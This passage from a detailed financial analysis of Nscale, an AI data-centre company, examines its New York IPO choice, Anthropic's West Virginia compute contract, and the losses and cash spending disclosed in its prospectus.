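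By then, Morgan Stanley had joined Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan as a lead underwriter. Rijo also lists ten other banks that take orders, including RBC, Bank of America and Mizuho, and nine co-managers, which usually sell a small part of the shares. His list totals 22 banks, while 24/7 Wall St. counts 23.

24/7 Wall St. also takes the quality of the lead banks as a sign that they and Nscale expect strong institutional demand. This is weak evidence because joining a syndicate costs a bank little, even though underwriters earn their fees only if the shares sell. The syndicate also did not prevent the postponement.

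### The reasons from Nscale's side

The source close to Nscale said the company chose New York because the US has a deeper pool of capital and more of its investors have specialist knowledge of AI infrastructure (Koopman, 2026, *Nscale vows stay in UK despite £35bn US stock market listing*; the pound sign in the headline should be a dollar sign). The source added that the decision was not a verdict on London, which remained attractive for companies with different needs.

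Much of this would apply to any technology company. When the British payments company Wise said in June 2025 that it would move its main listing to New York, TNW's *Why tech companies are snubbing the London Stock Exchange* (2025) summed up the attraction as higher valuations, more capital and a greater appetite for risk. The chip designer Arm had made the same choice in 2023. But Nscale needs far more money than Wise or Arm did.

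### How well the reasons hold up

Companies raise much more capital through IPOs in the US than in London. Technology IPOs in London raised a record £6.6 billion in 2021, about a seventh of what technology IPOs raised in the US that year, according to Deloitte. London then had several poor years, and in 2025 all its IPOs together raised roughly £2 billion, a little less than the $3 billion that Nscale wanted. In November 2026 Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its US offering, the largest on record according to the Associated Press.

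Nscale would also have been an unusually large newcomer in London. Between 2018 and mid-2025, the average company joining London's Main Market was worth $873 million, compared with $4.1 billion on the New York Stock Exchange, according to Bird & Bird's *London Calling*. At the $35 billion valuation Nscale was reportedly seeking, it would have been worth 40 times the London average and about nine times the New York average.

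These figures measure how much companies raised, not how much investors would have paid. Large American funds can buy shares in London, and London's totals are low partly because few big companies have tried to list there. But Nscale needed the money soon and had little reason to test how much a large company could raise there.

The argument about specialist investors rests mainly on CoreWeave and Nebius, the US-listed neoclouds that investors most often compare with Nscale. CoreWeave listed in March 2025 at about $23 billion and was worth about twice that by early 2026, according to Wang and Vinn, when Nscale was hiring its banks. A fund manager who already owned CoreWeave would have had a view on how long chips last and how much debt a neocloud can carry. London had no listed neocloud of similar size. Both companies trade on Nasdaq, though, so the comparison explains Nscale's choice of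 the US but not of the New York Stock Exchange.

Analyst coverage is a weaker reason for choosing New York. The main advantage is that US analysts already follow CoreWeave and Nebius and have models they can adapt. Banks that sell an IPO usually start publishing research on the company a few weeks later, so Nscale could expect plenty from its 22 banks, but many of them also have analysts in London who could have covered it there.

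Nscale also didn't need a US listing to borrow American money. It closed its loan of up to $1.85 billion for Texas while still private, and British companies without a US listing regularly sell bonds to American institutions. Listed shares make it easier to issue convertible debt, because lenders can see what the shares are worth and sell them after conversion. Regular filings with the SEC may also reassure lenders. These advantages are useful to a company with this much to build, but hardly enough to decide where it lists.

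Where a company does business can matter more. In December 2025 advisers to SumUp, another British payments company, recommended a European listing because so little of its revenue came from the US, according to Bloomberg's *Europe’s IPO Hopefuls Are Now Thinking Twice About Going Abroad* (2025). The same reasoning supports a New York listing for Nscale, whose two main customers are American. Anthropic's Monarch contract and Microsoft's original Texas order alone make up more than half of its total contract value.

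But most of that came after the decision. When Nscale sent its draft to the SEC in February, it had the Texas order but neither the Monarch site nor Anthropic's contract. Monarch could have influenced the choice only if talks were already well advanced.

Index membership would have been a reason to choose London, because funds that track a major index have to buy its members' shares. The S&P 500 has long required recent profits, which Nscale does not have, and the Nasdaq-100 includes only companies listed on Nasdaq. The FTSE 100 has no profit test, and a British company worth anything near $35 billion would easily be large enough for it.

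Size and listed peers are therefore the most convincing reasons, and they are the two the source gave. They may not have been the real ones, because Nscale would have made the same decision if it had hoped to get CoreWeave's valuation, and that reason would have sounded worse.

### Form S-1 instead of Form F-1

Nscale filed a Form S-1, as American companies do. Most foreign companies that list in the US use a different prospectus, Form F-1, which Arm filed in 2023. AccessIPOs had told its readers to watch for an F-1 from Nscale.

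The F-1 is open to "foreign private issuers". A company incorporated abroad loses that status if US residents hold more than half of its voting shares and at least one of these is true: most of its directors or most of its executives are US citizens or residents, most of its assets are in the US, or it runs its business mainly from the US. A company that qualifies may still choose to use the domestic forms.

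It is unclear which of these applies to Nscale. Many of its investors are American, including Nvidia, Dell and 8090 Industries, but Aker is Norwegian and the founders came from Australia. If Nscale did still qualify, it might not have for long, because the IPO would bring in more American shareholders and most of the company's assets would probably be in the US once Monarch was full of chips. Starting with the S-1 would avoid a change of reporting system soon after listing.

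The choice of form affects what shareholders learn after the IPO, and how soon.

| | Domestic filer (Form S-1) | Foreign private issuer (Form F-1) |
|---|---|---|
| Annual report | Form 10-K, within 60 to 90 days of the year's end | Form 20-F, within four months |
| Accounts during the year | Every quarter | Half-yearly at least, under exchange rules |
| Major events | Form 8-K, usually within four business days | Form 6-K, mainly for news the company has to publish elsewhere |
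| Accounting rules | US rules | US or international rules |
| Shareholder meetings | US rules on voting documents | Home-country rules |

The deadline for reporting major events may matter most for a company with two dominant customers. A domestic filer must normally disclose the early termination of a material contract within four business days. Quarterly accounts would show whether new sites were starting to bring in revenue, although the SEC has been considering whether to let domestic companies report twice a year instead.

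Using American accounting rules also makes Nscale easier to compare with CoreWeave. According to Rijo, Nscale gave up its right as an emerging growth company to adopt new accounting standards later than larger companies do. Telecompaper's *Nscale sets co-ordinates for IPO in New York* reports that the company is also registering ordinary shares. Many foreign companies, including Arm, instead sell depositary receipts, which are certificates that represent shares held by a bank.

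Nscale will still be a British company after listing in New York, so some British rules will still apply to it. UK company law treats a British company on the New York Stock Exchange as "quoted", which means its shareholders get a binding vote on directors' pay policy at least every three years. Pay could become contentious. Payne, who is 32, received £17.2 million in 2025, which The Week's *Nscale’s $35bn IPO* (2026) called remarkable for the leader of a company of Nscale's age and size.

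### What London had to offer

London's listing rules had become more favourable to companies like Nscale. In July 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority, the British markets regulator, merged the London exchange's two main classes of listing into one. It dropped the requirement for a three-year financial record, which Nscale, founded in May 2024, could hardly have met. It also stopped requiring a shareholder vote on most large acquisitions, which would have suited Nscale because it agreed to buy a power developer and a software business within five months.

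The regulator also relaxed its limits on shares with extra votes, because founders often listed in New York to keep control of their companies. Nscale did not need this change, since each of its ordinary shares will carry one vote, apart from a non-voting class for Nvidia.

In November 2025, the government gave newly listed companies a three-year exemption from the 0.5% tax that buyers pay on British shares. This would have had limited appeal to Nscale, because trades in a British company's shares through the American settlement system are generally already exempt, with no time limit.

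Most of the companies from the Americas that have joined the London exchange since 2017 were small or medium-sized. Lawyers who promote London can point out that 91 joined in all and only 23 companies went the other way, according to BCLP, a law firm. Bird & Bird, also a law firm, recommends London for smaller companies, which can struggle to get noticed in the US. Nscale was seeking $3 billion, so it did not have that problem.

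London's reputation as a place to list had also suffered. According to Fortune (2025), Cobalt Holdings, a metals company backed by Glencore, abandoned a $230 million London IPO in the same week as Wise's announcement. The Treasury had just met the digital banks Monzo and Revolut to persuade them to list in the UK if they went public. It is not publicly known whether the Treasury tried the same with Nscale.

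### A national champion lists abroad

The government had more at stake with Nscale than with most companies that have left for New York. It wrote in its 2025 plan that "We must be an AI maker, not just an AI taker", a line that Computer Weekly's *Nscale explained* quotes to show why ministers took up the company. Two government press releases, one of them about Loughton, referred to "British firm Nscale". *Nscale files for $35bn US listing* (Grice, 2026) recalls that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the company a "national champion for the UK". Nscale encouraged this view by describing itself as Britain's only "full-stack sovereign" provider, meaning it could supply everything from the building to the software under national control.

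Koopman called the decision "another blow" to London's efforts to keep its fastest-growing technology companies. TNW's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale* had made a similar complaint in August, when Anthropic signed up for Monarch, that Britain's largest AI infrastructure business was investing its money and selling its shares abroad. Much of the other criticism was about price. According to The Week, the Financial Times blog FT Alphaville thought the $35 billion valuation looked heroic. That objection would have applied equally to a London listing.

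Nscale's side answered that where a company lists is separate from where it builds. The source told Koopman that the headquarters and the ultimate parent company would stay in Britain, where Nscale had created 400 to 500 jobs, and that British staff could build and run systems for customers abroad. In August Nscale doubled its London office space, making room for another 300 people. It also plans to let small investors in Britain buy shares in the IPO through RetailBook, an online service, according to Grice.

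The answer is fair about jobs and tax residence, since neither depends on the exchange. But the City of London still loses most of the fees and trading that a large new listing brings. The government's larger hope also remains unmet, because most of the computing power Nscale has contracted to build is in the US, Norway and Portugal, and would be there even if the shares traded in London.

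## August 2026: Anthropic's $44.6 billion contract in West Virginia

On 25 August 2026, Anthropic signed four agreements to rent computing power at Monarch, Nscale's planned campus in West Virginia. The agreements are worth up to $44.6 billion, slightly more than the total Microsoft had ordered for four sites since September 2025. The full amount depends on one building, which Nscale has not yet raised the money to construct.

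### The site and its power supply

Monarch covers up to 2,250 acres, or about nine square kilometres, near the town of Point Pleasant on the Ohio River. measuredai reports in *Microsoft's Monarch Option* that for three years the plan was to build a hydrogen plant there. Nscale gained control of the site in March 2026 by agreeing to buy AIP, and set up a power division in Houston at the same time. Payne said then that AI infrastructure has to be where the demand is, and that much of that demand is in the United States.

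West Virginia has almost no data centre industry but plenty of natural gas. In 2025 it passed House Bill 2014, which allows "microgrid districts", areas that run on their own power plants outside the usual utility system. CommercialSearch's *Nscale to Buy AIPCorp, Take Over 8 GW Megaproject* reports that Monarch has this designation. The law also stops counties and towns from using zoning or noise rules to block a certified site, which removes a common cause of delay.

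Generating its own power should spare Nscale a grid delay like the one at Loughton. Monarch will burn gas from two nearby pipelines. The standard equipment for a plant this size has a waiting list of several years, so Nscale plans to link about 1,000 smaller Caterpillar generators into one power plant, The Information reports. Stu Pann, a senior adviser to Nscale, told the publication that these machines are quick to install and already power oil rigs and other data centres.

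If one generator in a thousand fails, it will hardly affect the campus. An interruption to the gas supply would be much more serious, because the campus is off-grid and can't draw power from a utility instead. Nscale will also have to run a large power station, which it has never done.

Nscale expects two gigawatts of power by the first half of 2028 and about eight by 2031. According to Nscale's page on the campus, the first phase will have 1.38 gigawatts of computing capacity. That equals three buildings of 460 megawatts each, and Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract* describes Anthropic's building as the first of three. The rest of the two gigawatts is presumably for cooling and spare generators.

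The later stages are much less certain. Eight gigawatts would be nearly six times what Nscale had running or under contract at all its sites at the end of August. Nscale's page lists a planned investment of more than $69 billion, and TNW, citing planning documents, gives about $71 billion for the "full campus" and its power plant. Neither amount could pay for eight gigawatts, since the first building alone needs at least $30 billion, so both figures probably describe the first phase.

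### What exists so far

Construction had begun by spring 2026, when a state inspector recorded "large dust clouds" rising from the site, according to measuredai. West Virginia has certified the microgrid, but that certification does not replace the air-quality permits that gas generators need.

Nscale has chosen its generators and chips, but it can't yet pay for the whole order. Its filings say it has not secured the money to build or equip the first building, according to a Financial Times report of 30 October (relayed in Dina, 2026, *Huang told Nscale to ‘try less sleep’*). In an amendment to its prospectus on 12 November, Nscale still put the shortfall at $30 billion or more (Dina, 2026, *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*).

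Anthropic's capacity is due to start in late 2027, about a year after that amendment. Conventional construction takes at least twice as long. Prefabricated units, which Nscale has used at Glomfjord, could save time, but Anthropic's building will have about fifteen times Glomfjord's capacity. The schedule looks very tight, even if lenders commit the money soon.

### From Microsoft to Anthropic

Microsoft was the first customer Nscale announced for Monarch. On 17 March 2026 Nscale said that Microsoft had signed a letter of intent for up to 1.35 gigawatts of Vera Rubin chips, nearly all of the first phase. The chips were to arrive in stages from late 2027.

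A letter of intent records the main terms that two companies hope to agree on. It gives both a reason to pay lawyers and engineers to work out the details, and the seller can show it to investors. The plan to buy is usually not binding, but some clauses usually are, such as a duty to keep the talks confidential or a promise not to negotiate with anyone else for a few weeks. The customer can therefore normally withdraw because it has changed its mind, whereas abandoning a signed contract without cause is likely to bring a claim for the lost rent.

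Microsoft withdrew during the summer, according to TNW. Google also declined the capacity, according to a report by the news site Semafor that TNW cited in early September.

Microsoft kept its orders at three other sites, and Google is to take over Nscale's London data centre, so neither company was avoiding Nscale altogether. If Reuters is right about the Texas expansion, Microsoft may have become more cautious about adding capacity in general. Google designs its own AI chips and has less need of Nvidia's. Still, both had the money to take the space and the expertise to judge the site, so their decisions to decline are a mild warning about Monarch, or at least about the terms on offer.

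Anthropic signed in August 2026 for only about a third of the capacity in Microsoft's letter. According to Data Centre Review, Aker disclosed a contract of about $45 billion at Monarch in a regulatory notice without naming the customer, and Reuters identified the customer as Anthropic, citing a person familiar with the matter. Nscale named Anthropic in its prospectus in September.

### What the agreements require

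The agreements cover the 460-megawatt building for six years, with Vera Rubin chips throughout. The $44.6 billion is the maximum value. According to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports Anthropic, Nscale Talks on Second Computing Deal* (2026), the amount Nscale expects to collect depends on delivering the capacity and keeping it available, and on the acceptance test in one of the four agreements.

Anthropic can withdraw from the contract if Nscale does not secure its financing by a set deadline, according to Dina, citing the Financial Times. The agreements also contain milestones and strict standards for the continuous supply of computing power, and Li reports that Anthropic may be able to terminate if Nscale misses them. A late building would presumably count as a missed milestone.

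These rights would hurt Nscale at different times. If the financing deadline passes, Nscale would lose its tenant before spending most of the $30 billion, and would be left with a cleared site, some generators and whatever it had paid in deposits. That would badly damage its plans, but the company could probably survive.

A failure after construction would be far worse. If the building opens late, or the generators can't keep the chips running reliably enough, Nscale could lose Anthropic after borrowing the money and installing the equipment. It could rent the chips to someone else, but it would have to find a tenant for 460 megawatts quickly while it owed interest on the debt.

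*Anthropic letter på sløret om Nscale-avtale* (Resvoll, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own IPO prospectus describes extensive commitments to Nscale. A company would have little reason to describe a letter of intent that way, so the description supports Nscale's account of the deal as a binding contract with conditions.

### What Anthropic is paying

Spread evenly over six years, $44.6 billion is about $7.4 billion a year. That is roughly 26 times Nscale's annualized revenue for the first half of 2026. Divided by 460 megawatts, the yearly amount is about $16 million per megawatt.

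Nscale had nearly 289,000 chips running or under contract in August before Anthropic signed, and 461,000 at the end of the month. If Anthropic accounts for the whole increase, it is renting about 172,000 chips. Each chip would then have about 2.7 kilowatts of power, which is plausible for Vera Rubin, and would cost Anthropic about $4.90 an hour.

The closest comparison is Microsoft's October 2025 order for Texas and Portugal.

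| | Anthropic at Monarch | Microsoft in Texas and Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| Contract value | Up to $44.6 billion | Up to $14 billion |
| Power | 460 MW | About 260 MW |
| Chips | About 172,000 Vera Rubin (estimate) | 116,600 GB300 |
| Value per megawatt, full term | $97 million | $54 million |
| Value per chip, full term | $259,000 | $120,000 |

Anthropic is paying about 80% more per megawatt than Microsoft over the full term. If Microsoft's contract lasts five years rather than six, the gap per year is closer to 50%. Much of the difference must come from the chips, since Vera Rubin is a newer generation that costs more and does more work with the same power. Anthropic is also a riskier customer than Microsoft, so Nscale's lenders are likely to charge more, which Nscale has to recover in the rent. The price may also include electricity, because Nscale will be generating it.

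At this rent, each month of delay would push back about $620 million of revenue.

### Why Anthropic wanted the building

Anthropic was short of computing power. It said earlier in 2026 that growing use of its Claude models was straining its infrastructure, according to EconoTimes, and it had limited how much customers could use them. Monarch won't ease the shortage until the end of 2027 at the earliest, so Anthropic was buying for the demand it expects by then. TNW suggests Anthropic also had another motive, because secured capacity would look good in the prospectus for its own listing.

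The Nscale contract is large even by Anthropic's standards, but Anthropic has made other deals of similar size. TNW lists a $50 billion deal with Fluidstack, another cloud company, and a $45 billion deal with SpaceX. Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* adds a $10 billion data centre contract in Norway with Volta and a $5 billion server deal with the chipmaker AMD. Anthropic also agreed at the start of September to rent $35 billion of computing power from Lambda, according to Wallstreetcn, the Chinese site that publishes Li. Wallstreetcn put Anthropic's total commitments over eleven months at $517 billion.

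By that count, about 9% of what Anthropic has arranged to buy would come from Nscale, and Anthropic accounts for more than 40% of what Nscale has contracted to sell. If Monarch runs late, Anthropic can rely on its other suppliers, though the loss of 460 megawatts would still affect it.

### Proof of demand, or a transfer of risk

In Nscale's favor, it signed a binding contract for the first building within months of losing Microsoft, at a much higher price per megawatt than Microsoft had agreed to pay in Texas. DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal* (2026) and EconoTimes report that in October Anthropic was in talks with Nscale about a second building of 460 megawatts on the same campus, for about another $45 billion. With that building, Anthropic would take two-thirds of Monarch's first phase.

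The second deal does not seem to have been signed by 12 November. Nscale's active and signed contracts totalled $105.8 billion in that day's filing, according to Dina, only $2.4 billion more than at the end of August.

The contract is good evidence that AI developers want more computing power than they can get, but weaker evidence that they want it from Nscale in particular. Anthropic has been signing with almost anyone who can offer a credible site, including a week-old startup, according to TNW. The Information argues that Nscale would probably not exist without such extreme demand. If so, Monarch's remaining buildings will be easy to fill while the shortage lasts but may be hard to fill afterwards.

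Critics of the deal focus on who would bear the losses if something goes wrong. Nscale has to spend most of the money before Anthropic's rent comes due, while Anthropic mainly risks a delay to its own plans. The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* argues more broadly that sites like this weaken Nscale's case to investors. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *What the Price Believes*, values Nscale's contracted business at $16 billion if delivered, and argues that any higher price assumes Monarch will both fill up and get financing.

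Some of this is normal, because few customers would promise $44.6 billion for an unfinished building without being able to cancel if it never opened, and a neocloud earns its profit partly by taking construction risk that its customers don't want. The financing condition also gives Nscale some protection, because Nscale is unlikely to spend the full $30 billion before lenders have committed the money. Nvidia may also take on part of the risk, since it has been in talks to guarantee the building's value.

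But Anthropic could also use its termination rights to lower the price. If Nscale missed a milestone in 2027 and rents for AI chips had fallen by a fifth, Anthropic could threaten to leave unless Nscale matched the market, which would save Anthropic about $1.5 billion a year. If rents had risen instead, Anthropic could overlook the missed milestone and keep its old price, so Nscale wouldn't benefit from the increase.

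If Anthropic is still short of computing power at the end of 2027, it will probably tolerate a delay of a few months, because no other supplier could replace 460 megawatts quickly. If its other suppliers have delivered by then and demand for Claude has slowed, Nscale would have to meet every deadline to be sure of keeping Anthropic as a tenant.

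## September 2026: Revenue, costs and the loss in the prospectus

In the first half of 2026, Nscale had revenue of $140.6 million and lost $1.02 billion. Revenue is still small because most of the capacity that Microsoft has ordered is not running yet, and Nscale will earn nothing from Anthropic before late 2027. The direct costs of running data centres and developing technology account for only about a tenth of the loss. Much of the rest probably comes from accounting charges, which grew as the shares Nscale had promised to investors became more valuable.

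### Revenue and direct costs

In the table below, revenue and the first two lines of costs come from Rijo. The annual net losses come from an article in the Chinese newspaper Securities Times, *AI Computing Company Backed by Nvidia Makes a Dash for a US IPO*, which also reports a 176% increase in the half-year loss. "Everything else" is the remainder.

| $ million | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
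|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 19.1 | 33.0 | 10.4 | 140.6 |
| Cost of revenue, before depreciation | −12.8 | −45.6 | −7.8 | −189.6 |
| **Left after cost of revenue** | **6.3** | **−12.6** | **2.6** | **−49.0** |
| Product and technology | In the line below | −19.9 | −7.9 | −51.3 |
| Everything else | −84.5 | −729.3 | About −364 | −919.8 |
| **Net loss** | **−78.2** | **−761.8** | **About −369** | **−1,020.1** |

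Holloway (2026), in *Nscale IPO filing reveals $1.02bn loss, 1,252% revenue surge*, leads with the growth in revenue, which is so high mainly because Nscale earned so little a year earlier. Revenue grew by a more ordinary 73% in 2025. Some of the 2024 revenue may not have come from AI, since Nscale was still winding down its bitcoin mining that December.

Revenue rose sharply in the second quarter of 2026. First-quarter revenue was about $37 million, according to The Next Web, which leaves about $104 million of the half-year total for the second quarter. Nscale attributed much of the increase to GPUs at sites in Portugal and Norway that began operating during the half-year, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Estimates Revenue at 14 Times Year-Earlier Level in IPO Filing* (2026).

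Cost of revenue is what a company spends directly to provide its service. For a neocloud, that usually means electricity, rent for data centre space and the staff who keep the machines running. Nscale spent 67 cents on these for every dollar it earned in 2024, $1.67 in the second half of 2025 and $1.35 in the first half of 2026. In the last two periods, it was therefore losing money on its service even before counting the cost of the chips.

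An innocent explanation is that Nscale opened several sites at once and had to run them before their customers started paying. If it had spent the $189.6 million evenly over the half-year, second-quarter revenue would just have covered that quarter's costs of about $95 million. But costs probably rose along with revenue in the second quarter, because more chips were running.

Compared with the second half of 2025, revenue rose by $118 million and cost of revenue by $152 million, widening the gap between them by $34 million. If the new sites are profitable to run, revenue should overtake cost of revenue once they have been open for a few full quarters. Whether it does would be better evidence about the business than the net loss, which depends heavily on items that have little to do with data centres.

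Spending on product and technology, mostly for engineers and software development, was more than six times as high as a year earlier. This spending will probably rise again if Nscale completes its purchase of Anyscale, which it announced a month after the half-year ended.

### Why the loss is so much larger

The "everything else" line includes depreciation, administration, sales, share awards to staff, interest and changes in the value of financial instruments. The 2025 results help to separate these, because Nscale's revenue hardly changed that year while its net loss rose and fell sharply.

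| Period | Revenue, $ million | Net loss, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 10.4 | About 369 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 10.9 | About 64 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 11.7 | 329 |
| First half of 2026 | 140.6 | 1,020 |
| Third quarter of 2026 (estimate) | 166.9 | 672 |

A company's running costs do not normally fall by more than half in one quarter and then increase fivefold in the next. Nscale's net loss for the first nine months of 2025 was $433.3 million, but its operating loss, which excludes interest, tax and gains or losses on financial instruments, was only $67.6 million. Those excluded items accounted for the other $366 million, or 84% of the net loss.

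Interest is too small to explain that. Nscale owed $78.9 million at the end of 2025, according to Dina, and a year's interest on that at 15% would be about $12 million. The most likely cause is a change in the value of financial instruments, particularly agreements that gave investors a right to shares.

Suppose an investor lends a company $100 million and may convert the loan into shares at a price that values the whole company at $3 billion. If the company's value then rises to $15 billion, those shares are worth $500 million. Under American accounting rules, a company often has to record such a loan at its current value. It then shows a liability of $500 million instead of $100 million and books the $400 million difference as a loss, although it has paid no cash.

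Nscale's value rose by almost exactly that proportion between September 2025 and March 2026, from about $3.1 billion to $14.6 billion. SAFEs commonly give investors a discount on the price of the next round, and if Nscale's $433 million SAFE of October 2025 did so, it would have added to the losses. With a 20% discount, for example, the investors would have received shares worth $541 million, and Nscale would have booked a loss of $108 million.

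That is too little to explain losses on this scale, and the SAFE did not exist in the first half of 2025, so Nscale must have had other agreements of this kind. One may have been Aker's right to raise its stake from 9.3% to 12.2%. At the March valuation, the extra 2.9% was worth about $420 million. If Aker did not have to pay for those shares and Nscale recorded the right as a liability, that right alone could account for a large part of the losses since the autumn of 2025.

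These charges use no cash, but they reflect a real cost to existing shareholders. The investor in the example gets $500 million of shares for $100 million, which leaves the other owners with a smaller part of the company. Someone buying in the IPO would not bear this cost, because the price would already take the extra shares into account.

If Nscale's valuation falls while such an agreement is outstanding, Nscale may book a gain instead of a charge, which could reduce its net loss for that quarter. The revaluations stop once the investors convert their rights into ordinary shares, but the new convertible notes Nscale issued in September 2026 may produce similar gains and losses.

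### The estimates to September

On 12 November Nscale added estimates for the nine months to 30 September to its prospectus. Revenue was $307.5 million, 14.4 times the figure for the same months of 2025, and the net loss was $1.69 billion. Nscale had not finished closing its books for the quarter and warned that the final figures could differ materially. EconoTimes notes that Nscale's auditor, KPMG, had neither audited nor reviewed the estimates.

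Subtracting the first-half figures gives third-quarter revenue of $166.9 million and a net loss of $671.8 million. Revenue grew about 60% from the second quarter, slower than in the spring, when it nearly tripled from one quarter to the next.

The number of chips Nscale has running limits its revenue. It had about 25,000 running at the end of August. The third-quarter revenue figure works out at about $3 per chip per hour, assuming that they all ran throughout the quarter and brought in all of Nscale's revenue. Microsoft's October 2025 order came to $2.30 per chip per hour if the contract runs for six years, or $2.75 if it runs for five. Nscale's revenue is therefore about what one would expect from its chips, with no sign that many are idle.

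Nscale's operating loss for the nine months was $837.5 million. Adding back revenue gives operating costs of $1.15 billion, compared with $89 million a year earlier. Nscale spent $3.72 for every dollar of revenue, down from $4.17. Costs grew almost as fast as revenue, which rose to 14 times its earlier level. With that much growth, fixed costs such as a head office would normally shrink sharply relative to revenue. The overall ratio probably fell so little because Nscale is hiring and preparing sites for a business many times its present size.

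### How much of the loss was cash

The net loss exceeded the operating loss by $854 million. Interest could explain only a small part of this, because Nscale owed $137.4 million at the end of June, according to Dina, and did most of its borrowing after that. Even if it had owed the full September balance of $5.5 billion since 1 July, interest at 12% a year would have been about $174 million for the nine months.

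Depreciation also has to be estimated. If each of the 25,000 chips cost $50,000, including its share of servers and cabling, the total is $1.25 billion, or $250 million a year over five years. Many came into use during the spring, so half a year's depreciation, $125 million, is a reasonable guess.

| Nine months to 30 September 2026 | $ million | Paid in cash during the period? |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation (estimate) | 125 | No; Nscale pays when it buys the equipment |
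| Other operating costs, less revenue | 713 | Mostly, apart from share awards |
| Interest (upper estimate) | 174 | Mostly |
| Revaluations and other items | 680 | Mostly not |
| **Net loss** | **1,692** | |

On these assumptions, depreciation and revaluations total about $805 million, slightly under half of the loss. The non-cash portion is probably higher, because the interest estimate is on the high side and the second line includes share awards, which are also non-cash.

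Those awards may be large. In the first half, cost of revenue and spending on technology exceeded revenue by only $100 million. If the third quarter added another $100 million, more than $500 million of the second line would still be unexplained. Salaries could hardly account for that much, because 1,500 employees at $200,000 a year each would cost $225 million over nine months. The rest probably consists of share awards, advisers' fees for the year's acquisitions and perhaps write-downs on abandoned plans.

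When a company pays staff in shares, it must record the shares' value as a cost, usually spread over the years the employee must stay to receive them. The company keeps its cash, but existing shareholders again end up with a smaller part of the company. Many private companies also make share awards that employees receive only if the company lists. They record no cost for these awards until the IPO, then record several years' worth at once. If Nscale has made such awards, its first results after listing will include an unusually large loss.

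It is harder to separate operating losses from other losses in the first half. If the operating loss was spread evenly over the nine months, it was about $560 million by the end of June. The other $460 million of the $1.02 billion loss would then have arisen below the operating line, and very little of that can have been interest. A large share award in the spring would mean that operating costs made up more of the loss, but it would not increase the cash that Nscale spent.

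Many companies publish adjusted earnings that leave out most of the items in dispute here. Nscale would still have made a loss on such a measure, though a much smaller one. Its revenue fell short of its cost of revenue and technology spending by $5 million in the first half of 2025, $32 million in all of 2025 and $100 million in the first half of 2026. Including administrative costs would increase these losses, while excluding any share awards to engineers would reduce them a little.

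### Cash spent on building

Nscale's loss does not yet include most of its spending on chips and buildings. Its debt rose by about $5.4 billion in the third quarter, and it had $3.58 billion in cash at the end of September, according to EconoTimes. It must therefore have spent at least $1.8 billion in those three months, and more if it still had money from the Series C round when the quarter began. This total includes any borrowed money that went directly to suppliers.

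Operating losses can account for at most about $740 million of this. The rest, at least $1 billion, went on chips, buildings, acquisitions and interest, and was about six times what Nscale earned from customers in the quarter. Spending should increase, because Nscale has not yet paid for most of Anthropic's building.

Nscale could probably cover its operating losses for some time with $3.58 billion if it stopped building. But it needs new sites to fulfil most of its contracts, so how much money it needs depends mainly on how fast it builds and only slightly on whether its existing sites are profitable.

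### The missed forecast

In March 2026, The Information's *Nscale Crashes the Big Leagues of Data Center Developers* called Nscale the riskiest AI company, a label the writer had previously given to CoreWeave, Oracle and SoftBank. The publication had also seen Goldman Sachs forecasts that put Nscale's revenue at $1.5 billion in 2026 and $30 billion in 2027.

By the end of September, Nscale had earned about a fifth of the 2026 figure. To reach it, Nscale would need almost $1.2 billion in the fourth quarter, seven times as much as in the third. At $3 per chip per hour, that would take nearly 180,000 chips running for the whole quarter.

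Revenue will probably still rise in the fourth quarter. The value of Nscale's active contracts, those under which it is already providing service, rose from $2.6 billion at the end of August to about $6.4 billion in the November filing, according to Dina. If revenue rose in proportion and the added capacity ran for the whole quarter, fourth-quarter revenue would be about $410 million, bringing the 2026 total to about $720 million. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, the total would be about $475 million. Both totals are less than half of the forecast.

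Most of the shortfall can be traced to one site in Texas, where Nscale originally promised to start Microsoft's 104,000 chips in the third quarter of 2026. The October 2025 order implies a rent of about $120,000 a chip, at which they would bring in between $2.1 billion and $2.5 billion a year. Half a year with all the chips running would have brought in at least $1 billion, enough to close the gap. Starting on time would have brought in less than that, because Nscale would have switched the chips on in stages, but the only other large site due to open in 2026 was the first one at Sines.

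This suggests that Nscale missed the forecast because construction ran late, not because it lacked customers or rents had fallen. That is only partly reassuring for a buyer of Nscale's shares, because nearly everything else the company has promised also depends on finishing sites on time.

Goldman's $30 billion forecast for 2027 was always far above what Nscale had under contract. The Energy Mag calculates that the contracts signed by the end of August were worth about $18 billion a year, including the Anthropic agreements, which did not exist when Goldman made the forecast. Even if every customer had its full capacity from 1 January 2027, Nscale would earn about 60% of the forecast from these contracts.

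Announced start dates suggest a much lower figure. The sites now running might bring in $1.6 billion in 2027, if the generous estimate for the fourth quarter is right. Texas could add about $1.1 billion if it opens at the start of the third quarter, and Narvik about the same if both of Microsoft's orders there run for half the year. The total would be roughly $4 billion, plus about $620 million for each month of 2027 that Anthropic's building is fully in service. Delays could lower the total and contracts with smaller customers could raise it, but nothing Nscale has announced would bring it near $30 billion.

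Monarch may have accounted for most of the forecast. At the price Anthropic later agreed to pay, the 1.35 gigawatts in Microsoft's letter of intent would earn about $22 billion in a full year. But Monarch's chips were not due to start arriving until late 2027. Goldman either expected Monarch to open much earlier than Nscale had announced or was counting on other projects that have not appeared.

### What future margins depend on

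Nscale bases its case for better margins on its take-or-pay contracts. According to EconoTimes, Nscale argues in its prospectus that these contracts give customers fixed prices for several years and give Nscale long-term contracted cash flows. Nscale also presents cheap renewable electricity, such as Norwegian hydropower, as an advantage over competitors, according to Securities Times.

Fixed prices protect Nscale's revenue from existing contracts if the market weakens. Securities Times warns that companies renting out computing power may lose pricing power as more capacity opens and AI models become more efficient. If that happened, existing customers would still owe the agreed rent, provided Nscale had met its own obligations, but new contracts and renewals would bring in less.

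But Nscale's own costs are not fixed in the same way. If construction, borrowing or electricity costs more than it expected when it signed, it will usually have to pay the difference itself unless the contract lets it pass the cost on. Its margin therefore depends on how well it estimated those costs, often years before opening a site.

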